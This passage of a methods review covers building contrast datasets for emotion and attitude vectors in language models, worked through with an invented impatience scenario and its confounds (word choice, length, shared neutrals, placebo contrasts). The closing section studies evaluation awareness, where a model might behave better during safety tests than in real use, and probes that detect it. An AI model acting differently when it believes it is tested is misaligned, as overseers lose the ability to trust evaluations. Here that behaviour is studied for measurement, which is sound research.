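where $a$ is the emotion's direction, $s_t$ is how strongly the reply expresses it, and $n_t$ is everything else, with an average of zero. The average of these differences is $\bar s\,a$, which is the difference of means that researchers normally use. Yong and colleagues subtract this average as unwanted bias, leaving $(s_t - \bar s)\,a + n_t$. They then remove the main directions of variation across all emotions and take the strongest remaining direction for each emotion as its vector. If every reply expressed the emotion equally strongly, nothing of $a$ would be left. Steering with their vectors did raise the emotion scores, perhaps because the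 strength varied enough between scenarios for some of $a$ to survive. The plain difference of means would be a safer choice.

### Generated, human-written and rewritten situations

Models wrote the final text in all three sets. The main alternatives are to collect people's descriptions of events they experienced, or to have a model rewrite people's posts in a uniform style.

| | Generated scenario | Human event description | Rewritten post |
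|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the event | A model, given a topic | Someone who was there | Someone who was there |
| Who chooses the words | A model | The same person | A model |
| Evidence for the emotion | The prompt and any later checks | The writer's own report or readers' ratings | Ratings of the original wording |
| Likely weakness | Typical plots and gestures | Uneven length, missing context, named emotions | Ratings that no longer fit the text |

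Human descriptions are useful mainly because their events are less predictable than those a model writes. A model asked for an impatient character will probably write about a queue, a clock or drumming fingers. A person might write about a father who reads the whole menu aloud before ordering his usual. But a person's description may also be a single line, such as "my dad at restaurants", or say outright that the writer lost patience.

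Rewriting fixes the format and removes the named emotion, but earlier ratings may no longer apply, as with the texts Lin and colleagues used. Yong and colleagues' seeds are a compromise, because they come from existing situations and a model supplies the detail. For impatience, builders could collect real events, have a model rewrite them to a common length, and get new ratings for the rewritten versions. Most of these events would involve one person losing patience with another, so the builders would still have to adapt them to an assistant and a user.

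### How the writing model changes the stories

Two models can write quite different stories from the same prompt. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by repeating the story method with two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote 1,539 stories, nine for each of the 171 emotions, from a prompt very similar to the original. Each model then read both sets of stories, which made it possible to separate the effect of the writer from that of the reader.

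They looked for the two main dimensions along which the emotion vectors differ and compared them with human ratings of the emotion words. The first dimension should correspond to valence and the second to arousal, which is how activated or intense an emotion is. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues had found correlations of 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. The highest correlations at any layer of the two open models were:

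| Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.43 |

Valence appears clearly with either set of stories, but the correlation with arousal is about twice as high with Gemma's. This is true for both reader models, so the difference must come from the stories themselves rather than from each model processing its own stories best.

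van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of arousal, but they did not test this. The stories also differ in length, with an average of about 215 words for Apertus and 144 for Gemma, and the study doesn't control for that. A longer story may contain more scene-setting, which would dilute the emotional part of the average. Another weakness is that nine stories can't cover 100 topics, so topics don't cancel as they do in the original design. If each emotion got nine topics at random, the leftover effect of topic on a vector would typically be a third as large as the effect of a single topic. This applies to both sets, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it adds noise to all four rows.

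Arousal helps distinguish impatience from boredom and weariness, which are also unpleasant but much less activated. An impatience vector built from stories like those from Apertus might respond to a bored reply almost as strongly as to an impatient one. A researcher who used only one model to write the stories would have no way of noticing this. Having a second model write half the stories for every topic takes little extra work and lets the builders compare the directions from the two halves.

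### Repeated plots and shared authorship

Even the best story-writing model repeats details. Sofroniew and colleagues print 60 randomly chosen stories, five for each of 12 emotions. A character called Marcus appears in eight of them, and someone wipes their hands on their jeans in four. In four of the five stories for "surprised", a character's mouth falls open or jaw goes slack.

Some repetition is harmless. Marcus appears in stories for seven emotions, including "desperate", "calm" and "proud", so his name should mostly cancel when researchers subtract the average emotion. The hand-wiping appears only with "desperate", "nervous" and "guilty", so it remains in those vectors and makes them more alike than the emotions themselves may be. The open mouths remain in the vector for surprise. These gestures convey the emotions, so they belong in some stories, but a vector that relies on them could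 miss surprise in text that doesn't describe bodies, such as an assistant's reply.

Repetition also means that the stories contain less information than their number suggests. If stories come in batches of $m$ and any two stories in a batch are correlated by $\rho$, then $n$ stories are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,200 stories in batches of 12 and an illustrative correlation of 0.3, this gives about 280. The true figure is probably lower, because the formula treats separate batches as independent, while one model wrote them all. If that model believes that impatient people drum their fingers, they will drum their fingers in every batch.

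Some evidence suggests that the published vectors capture more than the plots of the stories. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with them and asked "What just happened?", it generally replied that it had no context and did not invent events from the stories. The surprise vector also became active when a user mentioned an attached contract that wasn't there, a situation with no physical signs of surprise such as an open mouth.

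A related experiment by the same team was less successful. They had a model write dialogues in which a character expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. A classifier trained to recognise 15 emotions from the activations was right on 39% to 83% of held-out dialogues, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. When they applied it to natural documents, the highest-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion. They suspect the classifier had learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. This failure doesn't show that generated text is unsuitable in general, because they were looking for a lasting emotional state that may not exist in the form they assumed. But it shows that good results on held-out items can be misleading if the same procedure produced the training items.

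The other two studies could also have this problem. Wang and colleagues call their second set of 480 descriptions an out-of-domain test, but they made it by the same procedure as the first. Yong and colleagues split one pool of scenarios in half. Both tests show that a vector works on new situations, but not that it works on another author's writing. The builders of an impatience dataset could hold out whole topics, such as every scenario about spreadsheets, and also test on items written by a different model and by people. If performance falls only when the author changes, the vector probably reflects the original author's habits.

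### Provoking the assistant over several turns

Researchers can avoid stories altogether by giving the assistant a reason to react, as Soligo and colleagues did when they rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers over eight turns. Nobody names the emotion at any stage, the assistant itself expresses it, and the activations come from text the model produces in response to events in the conversation. The author of a story, by contrast, can describe a desperate man in a pawn shop without writing desperately.

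The drawback of these scenarios is that many models won't react to them. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who called its last response completely unhelpful and a waste of time. Its reply began, "I appreciate you being direct with me." One complaint wasn't enough to make this model impatient, and several may not be either.

Conversations also bring a confound that stories don't have, because the model may continue the tone of its own earlier replies. If one of the first seven replies happens to be irritable, the eighth could be irritable for that reason alone. Builders can test this by replacing the earlier replies with calm ones, keeping the user's messages, and regenerating only the last reply. If most of the irritation disappears, it came from the model's own earlier text.

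Replies from one conversation also shouldn't count as separate examples. By the formula above, eight replies with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones. Taking one reply from each of many conversations is better than taking eight from each of a few.

Repeated rejection may evoke the wrong attitude, such as Gemma's self-reproach. To evoke impatience with the user, a scenario should have an easy task and a user who slows it down. Sofroniew and colleagues found a hint that an inattentive user might work. When they had Claude choose between every pair of 64 activities, repeating an explanation because someone hadn't paid attention ranked below all eight neutral chores, including formatting tables and scheduling meetings. But a model can rank a task low and still do it patiently.

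### A scenario for impatience

Here is an invented scenario for the spreadsheet assistant:

> A user is making a holiday budget with the assistant's help. The user has asked twice how to undo a change, and both times the assistant answered that Ctrl+Z does it. After the first answer the user wrote, "Didn't read that, one sec," and after the second, "Sorry, was on my phone." Now the user types over a column of figures and asks, "How do I undo this?"

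The builders would write this as a conversation and keep the assistant's first two answers short and plain. The model under study would write only the third answer, so it couldn't copy an irritable tone from the earlier ones.

Each detail rules out another explanation. The shortcut works, so the assistant has no failing task to be frustrated with. The user is polite, so there is no insult to be angry about. The scenario has no deadline, because a deadline would give the assistant a good reason to be brief. The question is easy, and either "Press Ctrl+Z" or a remark about the user's phone would be a natural reply. The text doesn't mention patience, slowness or wasted time.

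One scenario covers only one cause of impatience. The builders could pair each of four causes (repetition, rambling, indecision and late replies) with each of 25 tasks, which gives 100 scenarios. Full pairing keeps any cause from being tied to one kind of task, such as spreadsheet work.

Before building all 100 scenarios, the builders should sample replies to a few and score them with the rubric. If 5% of the model's replies to a scenario were impatient, a sample of 20 would still contain none about 36% of the time, so 20 patient replies would not prove that the scenario fails. If 59 replies are all patient, the rate is probably below 5%, and the builders can add more repetitions or try another model. They could also fall back on stories about impatient characters, but would then have to test whether a vector from those stories responds to an impatient assistant.

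## Word choice: banned words, matched neutrals and placebo contrasts

A probe that responds to "I am furious" may have detected anger or just the word "furious". On texts that name the emotion, both explanations predict the same result. The spreadsheet scenario avoids this by never mentioning patience, but the patient and impatient replies may still differ in other words. If "already" and "again" appear in most impatient replies and few patient ones, the difference of means will include the effect of those words on the activations.

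Researchers can't completely separate impatience from word choice, because a reply expresses impatience through its words. But they can keep particular words from identifying the positive examples, and they can measure how well word choice still predicts the label.

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the story method of Sofroniew and colleagues with 205,200 new stories, using a different model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, to process them. About two-thirds of the way through the model, the emotion vectors' main dimension correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The correlation was already 0.48 in the model's static embeddings, the fixed numbers each token has before the model processes its context. For arousal, or how intense each emotion is, the correlation rose from 0.18 in the embeddings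 to 0.67 in the later layer. Individual words therefore convey a good deal about whether an emotion is pleasant, but much less about how intense it is.

### Banned words and matched neutrals

Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, tries to solve the problem in the texts themselves. The dataset has 480 short texts in the third person, all written by Keeman, a clinical psychologist:

| Part | Texts | Content |
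|---|---|---|
| Emotional vignettes | 192 | Eight emotions in six kinds of situation, four texts for each combination |
| Matched neutrals | 192 | One for each vignette, with the emotional element removed |
| Moderate vignettes | 48 | Milder versions in three of the six situations, two for each combination |
| Vivid neutral texts | 48 | Detailed descriptions without human stakes, such as a lathe machining brass |

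The emotions range from rage and grief to admiration and ecstasy, and the situations include financial betrayal, medical failure and inheritance. Every emotion occurs in every situation, so a probe can't identify rage by detecting money. If a probe responds as strongly to the vivid neutral texts, such as the one about the lathe, as it does to the emotional vignettes, it is detecting rich description rather than emotion.

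No vignette may contain the name of its emotion, a close synonym, a related form such as "furiously" or a phrase such as "lost his temper". Keeman checked the texts against lists of emotion words and rewrote those that broke the rule. In one rage vignette, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawal form. In the matched neutral, the fund has grown by four percent and the brother co-signed the account. Both texts are about 80 words long and include the same people and papers and a phone.

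Some differences remain even in this pair. The father has "thrown" the papers in the rage version and "sorted" them in the neutral one. The rage version also has eight sentences instead of six, because the father picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again in three short sentences. If other rage vignettes also use short sentences this way, a probe could respond to the clipped rhythm.

Keeman ran three text-analysis tools on the dataset:

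- The NRC Emotion Lexicon lists words that people associate with each of eight emotions. Such words made up 6.0% of the vignettes and 7.1% of the neutrals, and for six of the eight emotions their frequency did not depend on which emotion a vignette targeted.
- VADER scores a text's sentiment from the positive and negative values of its words. It rated the vignettes as clearly more negative than the neutrals.
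- A small neural network trained on Reddit comments assigns a text to one of seven categories. On average, it gave the vignettes a 0.439 probability of being emotional, compared with 0.287 for the moderate ones and 0.236 for the neutrals. But it named the right emotion for only 5.2% of the vignettes. On 90 texts from another dataset that contain emotion words, it was right 82.5% of the time.

Keeman concludes that the emotion lies in the situation, not the vocabulary, and that emotion keywords therefore can't explain any internal difference between a vignette and its neutral. That is true if "keywords" means the banned words, since none of the 441 strongly positive or negative words that VADER found in the texts was the name of an emotion. But "death" and "died" appeared eight times each and "wrong" ten times, and a probe could use those words instead.

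The size of the VADER result suggests this is a real concern. Keeman's test statistic counts in how many of the 192 × 192 pairings a vignette scores higher than a neutral. Dividing it by the number of pairings shows that a random vignette scored more negative than a random neutral 69% of the time. By the same calculation, the neural network rated the vignette as more emotional 73% of the time. VADER, which largely adds up word values, did almost as well as a model that uses context. It separated the texts with emotion words from the neutrals only 63% of the time, but that figure is probably low because pleasant and unpleasant emotions partly cancel.

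Keeman replies that VADER's scores often have the wrong sign. The median rage vignette is slightly positive (0.044), and the median amazement vignette is clearly negative (−0.450). This is good evidence that VADER isn't detecting the emotions. But a probe trained to separate vignettes from neutrals can do so without detecting emotion, by using any words that are more common in one set than in the other.

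The contrast between 5.2% and 82.5% also has more than one explanation. Guessing among seven categories would give 14.3%, so the network did worse than chance, and it tended to predict disgust for most emotions. The texts with emotion words came from different writers and described different events, so the two sets differ in more than vocabulary. A probe trained on the vignettes might still work even though a network trained on Reddit comments failed.

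In an earlier study of six Llama and Gemma models, Keeman used 96 of these vignettes. Probes separated them perfectly from their neutrals, starting between 9% and 38% of the way through the models. Keeman takes this as evidence that models detect emotion without keywords. But early layers have done relatively little to combine words, so the situational vocabulary alone might also explain the perfect separation there.

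Keeman's criticism of earlier datasets is partly too harsh. *AIPsy-Affect* lists the stories of Sofroniew and colleagues among materials that mark the emotion with words, although their prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. Hollowell read 300 new stories written from the same prompt. None used its own emotion's name, and Hollowell judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. The resulting vectors don't seem to be simple word detectors. In ordinary documents that contained a vector's emotion word, the highest activation fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. But at least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content, so the peaks are not good evidence that the vectors detect emotion.

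For impatience, banning words is easier in scenarios than in replies. Builders can keep "slow", "hurry" and "waste of time" out of a scenario, but "as I've now told you twice" is a sign of impatience under the rubric, and banning "now" and "twice" from replies would remove the attitude along with the words. Builders can instead use the same words in neutral replies, as in "Press Ctrl+Z twice to go back two steps." If "twice" is equally common in impatient and neutral replies, its average contribution roughly cancels, leaving the difference in how the impatient replies use it.

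### Changing only a number

Sofroniew and colleagues tested their vectors on 12 user prompts meant to evoke an emotion without naming it. The vectors generally responded most to the matching prompts. But a prompt that doesn't name the target emotion can still contain other emotional language. The prompt for "guilty" contains "I feel terrible", and the one for "loving" describes waking up "grateful" next to a spouse.

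Their number templates are much stricter. In one, the user writes "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and only X changes, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The researchers measured the emotion vectors' activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins, and found that they changed with the dose. A list of emotional words could not produce this result, because the model must distinguish safe doses from dangerous ones.

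A vector could still respond to large numbers in general. Builders of an impatience dataset can test for this with two templates in which X should have opposite effects. In "You've told me {X} times how to undo a change. How do I do it?", a larger X should make impatience more likely. In "You told me {X} days ago how to undo a change. How do I do it?", a larger X should make it less likely, because the user has had more time to forget. If the vector's activation rises with X in both templates, it is responding to the size of the number.

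Number templates are more useful for testing a vector than for building one. Few of the situations that make people impatient depend on a single number, so a dataset made only of templates would miss most of them.

### What a Tuesday–Thursday contrast can rule out

A *placebo contrast* applies the whole procedure to a difference that shouldn't matter. Researchers need one because subtracting two averages always gives a vector, even when the groups don't differ in any meaningful way. If they split 200 similar texts at random into two groups of 100, the group averages will typically differ by about 14% ($\sqrt{2/100}$) of the distance between a single text and the overall average.

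Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, included a placebo contrast in their study of jealousy toward someone who does better. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 200 pairs of short texts for each of four contrasts. One was jealousy itself, and two were what psychologists consider its main causes: whether the other person does better, and whether the activity matters to the narrator's self-image. The fourth, the placebo, was whether the events happen on a Tuesday or a Thursday. They chose these days because earlier research found that neither affects people's mood much.

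To extract each factor's vector, they asked the model to rate the factor in each text as high or low and took the difference in mean activations just before it answered. They then removed from each vector anything it shared with the other two, including the weekday vector. They wrote new scenarios covering every combination of the factors and used the three factor scores to predict how far each scenario's activations lay along the jealousy vector.

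In all eight models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the two psychological factors had strong positive weights, and the weekday's weight was close to zero. Steering with the vectors for the two real factors shifted the models' jealousy ratings in the expected directions, while steering with the weekday vector had little effect or lowered them slightly. Shou and Guan plot the values for the weekday placebo but don't state them, so readers can't tell exactly how small they were.

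The weekday vector had the same length as the others, so the size of the disturbance to the model can't alone explain the steering effects. The result also shows that the procedure doesn't make every difference in the text look important.

But the placebo was simpler than the contrasts it was meant to check. Replacing Tuesday with Thursday changes one unemotional word. In a sample pair for the other person's superiority, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show in both versions, but the next performer leaves the audience "amazed" in one and gets "nervous" and makes things "awkward" in the other. These versions differ by most of a sentence and contain different emotion words, so part of the superiority vector could come from those words, which the weekday pairs don't test.

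A stronger placebo would change just as much text. For instance, the next performer could do equally well in both versions, while the stage lights either amaze the audience or make them nervous. If the vector from these pairs also changed the jealousy ratings, other people's emotions would explain part of the original effect.

### Automatic gates and what they let through

Checking hundreds of pairs by hand takes time, so some researchers reject bad pairs automatically. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied 240 pairs, each with one moral and one neutral sentence. There were 40 pairs for each of six areas of morality, such as care and fairness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 1,200 candidate pairs from handwritten examples. Automatic checks covered the sentences' length ratio (at most 1.5), similarity in meaning, particular keywords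 and duplicates. A model then judged whether the neutral sentences were neutral.

These gates catch careless pairs, but they check each pair separately. A 30-word patient reply and a 20-word impatient one would pass, because their length ratio is exactly 1.5. If every pair has these lengths, they all pass, and the patient replies are on average 10 words longer. Builders therefore also need to check the average difference across all pairs.

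The gates don't stop individual words from revealing the label either. A typical pair is "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reports in a companion paper, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, that a classifier that sees only which words a sentence contains labeled 86% of these sentences correctly. A probe's high accuracy on them is therefore weak evidence that the model represents morality rather than just words like "betrayed".

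Reblitz-Richardson then wrote 200 harder pairs that keep the verb and change only one or two milder words. One sentence is "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today", and its partner replaces "protect" with "humiliate". Stricter rules also required the two sentences to differ by at most two words, share at least 60% of their content words and contain none of 47 strong words such as "murder". Accuracy from words alone fell to 63%.

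A word-based classifier's accuracy can't reliably fall to 50%, because some word must change if the label changes. Reblitz-Richardson therefore tests whether a probe works on sentences with different telltale words from those in its training data. The sentence pairs come in four types, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. A probe trained on three types reached an average accuracy of 84.8% on the fourth, compared with 59.8% for the word-based classifier.

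That comparison probably makes the probe look better than it should. The word-based classifier treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated, so it can't apply what it learned about one to the other. A model's static embeddings already place related words near each other, so a probe could transfer between them without using the context. A classifier trained on averaged static embeddings would be a fairer baseline. Still, accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as one would expect if the model has to combine the words first.

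An impatience dataset can use the same test, since its scenarios cover four causes of impatience. Builders can extract the direction from scenarios about repetition, rambling and indecision, then test it on scenarios about late replies. "Already" and "twice" are likely to be common in responses to repetition but rare in responses to lateness.

### Why each attitude needs its own neutrals

Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether the six moral directions resemble one another, and found an average cosine of 0.26 between them. To check whether any set of concepts would give a similar figure, the study included six placebo directions, built in the same way for non-moral properties such as tense, sentiment and topic. Their average cosine was only 0.013, so the moral directions share something that the placebo directions don't. Reblitz-Richardson notes that this could be emotional charge rather than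 morality.

In another version, all six non-moral concepts shared a single pool of 40 neutral sentences. Their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure, even though the concepts are largely unrelated.

A short calculation shows why this happens with differences of means. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ be the average activations for two unrelated concepts, and let $\mu_0$ be the average for the shared neutral pool. Measure all three from a common centre, and suppose that they are perpendicular and have the same length $m$. The directions are $\mu_i - \mu_0$ and $\mu_j - \mu_0$, so their cosine is

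$$\frac{(\mu_i-\mu_0)\cdot(\mu_j-\mu_0)}{|\mu_i-\mu_0|\,|\mu_j-\mu_0|} = \frac{m^2}{2m^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The whole similarity comes from subtracting the same neutral average twice. The study used trained probes rather than differences of means, but its figure of 0.53 is close to this prediction.

Researchers who subtract the same 100 plain replies from sets of impatient, angry and blunt replies could find cosines of about 0.5 between the resulting directions and conclude that the three attitudes are related, even if they aren't. If each attitude has its own matched neutrals, unrelated directions should have cosines near zero.

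### Removing neutral variation afterwards

Some confounds survive all these precautions, so researchers often clean the vector as well, as Sofroniew and colleagues did by removing the main directions of variation in neutral transcripts. The cleaned vector is

$$d' = (I - UU^{\top})\,d$$

Here $d$ is the original vector, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the columns of $U$ are the neutral directions, which are perpendicular to each other and have length 1.

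The correction is usually modest. On Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that it removed 18% of the variance of the emotion vectors, which implies a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.82} \approx 0.91$ between a typical vector before and after. Sofroniew and colleagues say that it reduced token-to-token fluctuations but that their main findings hold without it. In the earlier example with a 50-word gap, length made up 69% of the vector's squared size, so a correction of 18% would leave most of the confound in place.

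Whether the correction helps also depends on what researchers use the vector for. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) compared raw and cleaned vectors for eight emotions in two small Qwen models, using 12,810 neutral texts for the correction. Cleaning made the vectors better at recognising emotions. Steering along the cleaned positive–negative direction was also more effective than steering along any of 50 random directions, whereas the raw direction did not outperform them all. But cleaning did not consistently help probes tell positive texts from negative ones, and the researchers warn that it may discard relevant information. They also chose the layers by how well the cleaned vectors performed, which could favour those vectors.

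Some studies don't test whether removing neutral directions helps. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) cleaned its emotion vectors by removing directions found in 250 neutral stories, then ranked 23 emotions by how well they matched held-out stories. The correct emotion had an average rank of 3.9, compared with 12 by chance. This shows the cleaned vectors work, but the raw vectors might have worked just as well.

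An illustration shows how the choice of neutral texts can decide the outcome. Let $a$ be the true impatience direction and $b$ the direction for brevity, both of length 1 and perpendicular. The measured vector is $d = a + 1.5b$, as in the 50-word example, so its cosine with $a$ is 0.55. Now suppose that the correction removes a single direction $u$:

| What varies most in the neutral texts | Direction removed | Vector afterwards | Cosine with $a$ |
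|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly length | $u = 0.30a + 0.95b$ | $0.48a - 0.15b$ | 0.95 |
| Mainly warmth, with $w$ perpendicular to $a$ and $b$ | $u = 0.60a + 0.80w$ | $0.64a + 1.5b - 0.48w$ | 0.38 |

In the first case, the correction removes the brevity, overshooting slightly, but also removes about half the impatience. In the second, the neutral texts vary mainly in a quality that overlaps with impatience, so the correction makes the vector worse by removing some of the impatience and none of the brevity.

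For the spreadsheet assistant, good neutral texts would be plain answers that vary widely in length but little in warmth. There should also be many of them. Van der Ben and colleagues used 40 neutral stories, which can define at most 39 directions of variation, so the result could depend heavily on which 40 stories they had. Researchers can report results for both the original and cleaned vectors, and check that the cleaned one still responds to mild impatience.

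### A matched pair for impatience

The scenario from the previous section can be condensed and given a matched neutral. This is the version meant to evoke impatience:

> A user is making a holiday budget with the assistant's help. The assistant has explained twice that Ctrl+Z undoes a change. The user replied "Didn't read that, one sec" the first time and "Sorry, was on my phone" the second. Now the user types over a column of figures and asks, "How do I undo this?"

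And this is the neutral version:

> A user is making a holiday budget with the assistant's help. The assistant has explained how to add and sort rows. The user wrote "Just read that, one sec" after the first answer and "Works, even on my phone" after the second. Now the user types over a column of figures and asks, "How do I undo this?"

Each version has 58 words, four sentences and the same final question. Neither mentions patience or slowness. They still differ in several ways besides the user's inattention:

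| Remaining difference | Impatience version | Neutral version | What it may add to the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | The same question three times | Three different questions | Repetition, and copying of earlier answers |
| User's wording | "Didn't" and "Sorry" | "Just" and "Works" | Negation and apology |
| Outcome | The user hasn't followed the advice | The advice worked | Success or failure |
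| Answer needed | A brief reminder would do | A first explanation | Length of the reply |

A second neutral can remove most of these differences. The user's messages become "Didn't load yet, one sec" and "Sorry, blank on my phone", which changes only three words. The assistant still has to answer the same question three times, and the user still apologises, but the repetition is now due to a connection problem.

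The second neutral also has weaknesses. The failed connection might evoke frustration with technology, and a user who never saw the first two answers has good reason to want a full explanation. But the first neutral has different weaknesses, so if the impatient replies differ from both sets of neutral replies in the same direction, neither the repetition nor the faulty connection can explain the whole result. This comparison doesn't show whether that direction represents the assistant's attitude or just the fact that the user wasn't paying attention.

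The builders also need a placebo that changes three words, for example by replacing "holiday" with "wedding", "column" with "row" and "figures" with "dates" in the first version. The user is just as inattentive after these changes, so the replies should be equally impatient. If the vector from 100 such pairs separates new pairs about as well as the impatience vector does, good separation is no evidence that either vector represents an attitude. Steering with the impatience vector should also raise the judge's scores, while steering with the placebo vector at the same strength should leave them roughly unchanged.

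## Length and format: matching, crossed designs and surface-only classifiers

The two versions of the spreadsheet scenario have the same number of words, but the replies to them will probably differ in length. An impatient assistant is likely to write one curt line, while a patient one may write three sentences or a numbered list. As the first section showed, the difference of means then includes the effect of length as well as impatience.

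A reply's length can affect its average activation even if the model has no concept of brevity. Researchers average activations over the tokens of a reply, so the average covers only an opening in a seven-word reply but also includes explanations and closing remarks in a 60-word reply. Format has similar effects because a numbered list contains digits and line breaks that a sentence doesn't.

### Matching by length bins

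The simplest remedy is to keep only replies that have counterparts of similar length on the other side. Researchers sort the replies into ranges of length, called bins, and keep equal numbers from both sides of each bin. Here is an invented pool of 200 impatient and 200 patient replies:

| Words in the reply | Impatient | Patient | Kept on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 21–40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
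| 41–60 | 35 | 70 | 35 |
| 61–80 | 15 | 80 | 15 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 100 |

Before matching, the impatient replies are about 25 words shorter on average. Matching removes most of that gap but discards half the data, which makes the averages about 40% noisier. This is usually worthwhile, because collecting more replies can reduce noise but not a length gap. More seriously, matching discards 80 of the 90 shortest impatient replies, which may be the most typical.

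A small difference in length can remain within each bin. In the 21–40 word bin, for example, the impatient replies might average 27 words and the patient ones 34. Narrower bins reduce this difference but leave more replies without a match. Matching can also unbalance the topics, as filtering by score can, so builders should count the scenarios on each side afterwards.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, matched benchmark questions by length with messages people had sent to a chatbot. Before matching, the median question had 248 characters and the median message 113. Devbunova divided the questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of messages for each bin, giving 1,076 texts on each side with very similar lengths. This works well when one side has a large pool to draw from, such as a public collection of chats.

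Builders who write their own texts can match each pair from the start and discard fewer of them. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used 200 sentence pairs for each of five personality traits and matched the sentences in each pair for length, topic and grammatical structure.

### Crossing impatience with length

In a *crossed design*, builders vary the attitude and the confound independently, so that every combination occurs. For impatience and length, this requires four kinds of reply. The numbers in the table are illustrative positions along an impatience direction and a perpendicular shortness direction, with the same invented sizes as in the first section:

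| Kind of reply | Example | Impatience | Shortness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, impatient | "Ctrl+Z, as I've now told you twice." | 1 | 0.75 |
| Short, plain | "Ctrl+Z, which works for most changes too." | 0 | 0.75 |
| Long, impatient | "Hold Ctrl and press Z, which is what I said the first time and the second time. Press it again to go back a further step. I'd rather not explain this again." | 1 | 0 |
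| Long, plain | "Hold Ctrl and press Z, which works in the budget sheet and in most other programs. Press it again to go back a further step. Ctrl+Y brings an undone change back again." | 0 | 0 |

Both short replies have seven words and both long ones have 32. Researchers subtract plain from impatient within each length and then average the two differences:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\bar h^{+}_{\text{short}} - \bar h^{-}_{\text{short}}\right) + \left(\bar h^{+}_{\text{long}} - \bar h^{-}_{\text{long}}\right)\right]$$

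Here $\bar h^{+}_{\text{short}}$ is the average activation of the short impatient replies, and the other terms follow the same pattern. In the example, the difference is 1 for impatience and 0 for shortness at both lengths, so $d$ contains only impatience. Comparing the short impatient replies with the long plain ones would instead give 1 for impatience and 0.75 for shortness, and the resulting direction would have a cosine of 0.80 with the true direction.

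The formula also works when the four groups differ in size. Suppose a model produces 90 short and 10 long impatient replies, and 20 short and 80 long plain ones. If researchers pool each side, 90% of the impatient replies are short but only 20% of the plain ones are, so 70% of the length effect remains. Averaging within each length removes it and still uses all 200 replies, whereas matching would keep only 60. But the 10 long impatient replies count as much as the 90 short ones, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 92 replies spread evenly over the four groups. It is therefore better to write more long impatient replies.

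If the model represents impatience similarly in short and long replies, the two differences should point in nearly the same direction. Even if they were perpendicular and equally large, their average would have a cosine of 0.71 with each and could easily be mistaken for a general impatience direction. Reporting the cosine between the two differences, along with the cosine between differences computed from random halves of the data at one length, shows whether a low value is due to noise.

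Each two-level confound doubles the number of groups, so crossing impatience with length, lists and greetings takes 16 kinds of reply. Builders can assign each scenario one of the eight combinations of length, list and greeting and use it for both the impatient and plain replies, rather than writing all 16 kinds for every scenario. With 100 scenarios divided evenly, each combination gets 12 or 13.

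Models don't always follow length instructions, and they may follow them less often while playing a role. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, gave eight models the same tasks with and without an assigned role, such as cardiologist. The role lowered every model's accuracy on explicit constraints, including word counts and required formats, by 17 to 30 percentage points. An instruction to be impatient might have a similar effect. If only the impatient replies exceed a 40-word limit, they will again differ in length from the other replies.

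### Recognising a test or recognising its format

Research on *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, shows most clearly why crossing matters. A model with this ability might behave better during safety tests than afterwards. Researchers look for evaluation awareness the same way they look for an attitude, with two sets of texts and a probe, though it isn't an attitude itself.

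Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found such a probe in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They measured it by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen real request, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probe reached 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of tests. But neither baseline captures the layout of a multiple-choice question, and they noticed that the prompts the probe classified as tests were often more structured.

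Devbunova separated format from purpose with a crossed design. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the four sets of prompts were:

- **Tests in benchmark format** came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic.
- **Real requests in free form** were the opening messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users have shared. These are the messages matched by length above.
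- **Real requests in benchmark format** were ShareGPT requests that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured problems. DeepSeek-V3 first sorted the requests and rewrote only those that suited such a format.
- **Tests in free form** were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

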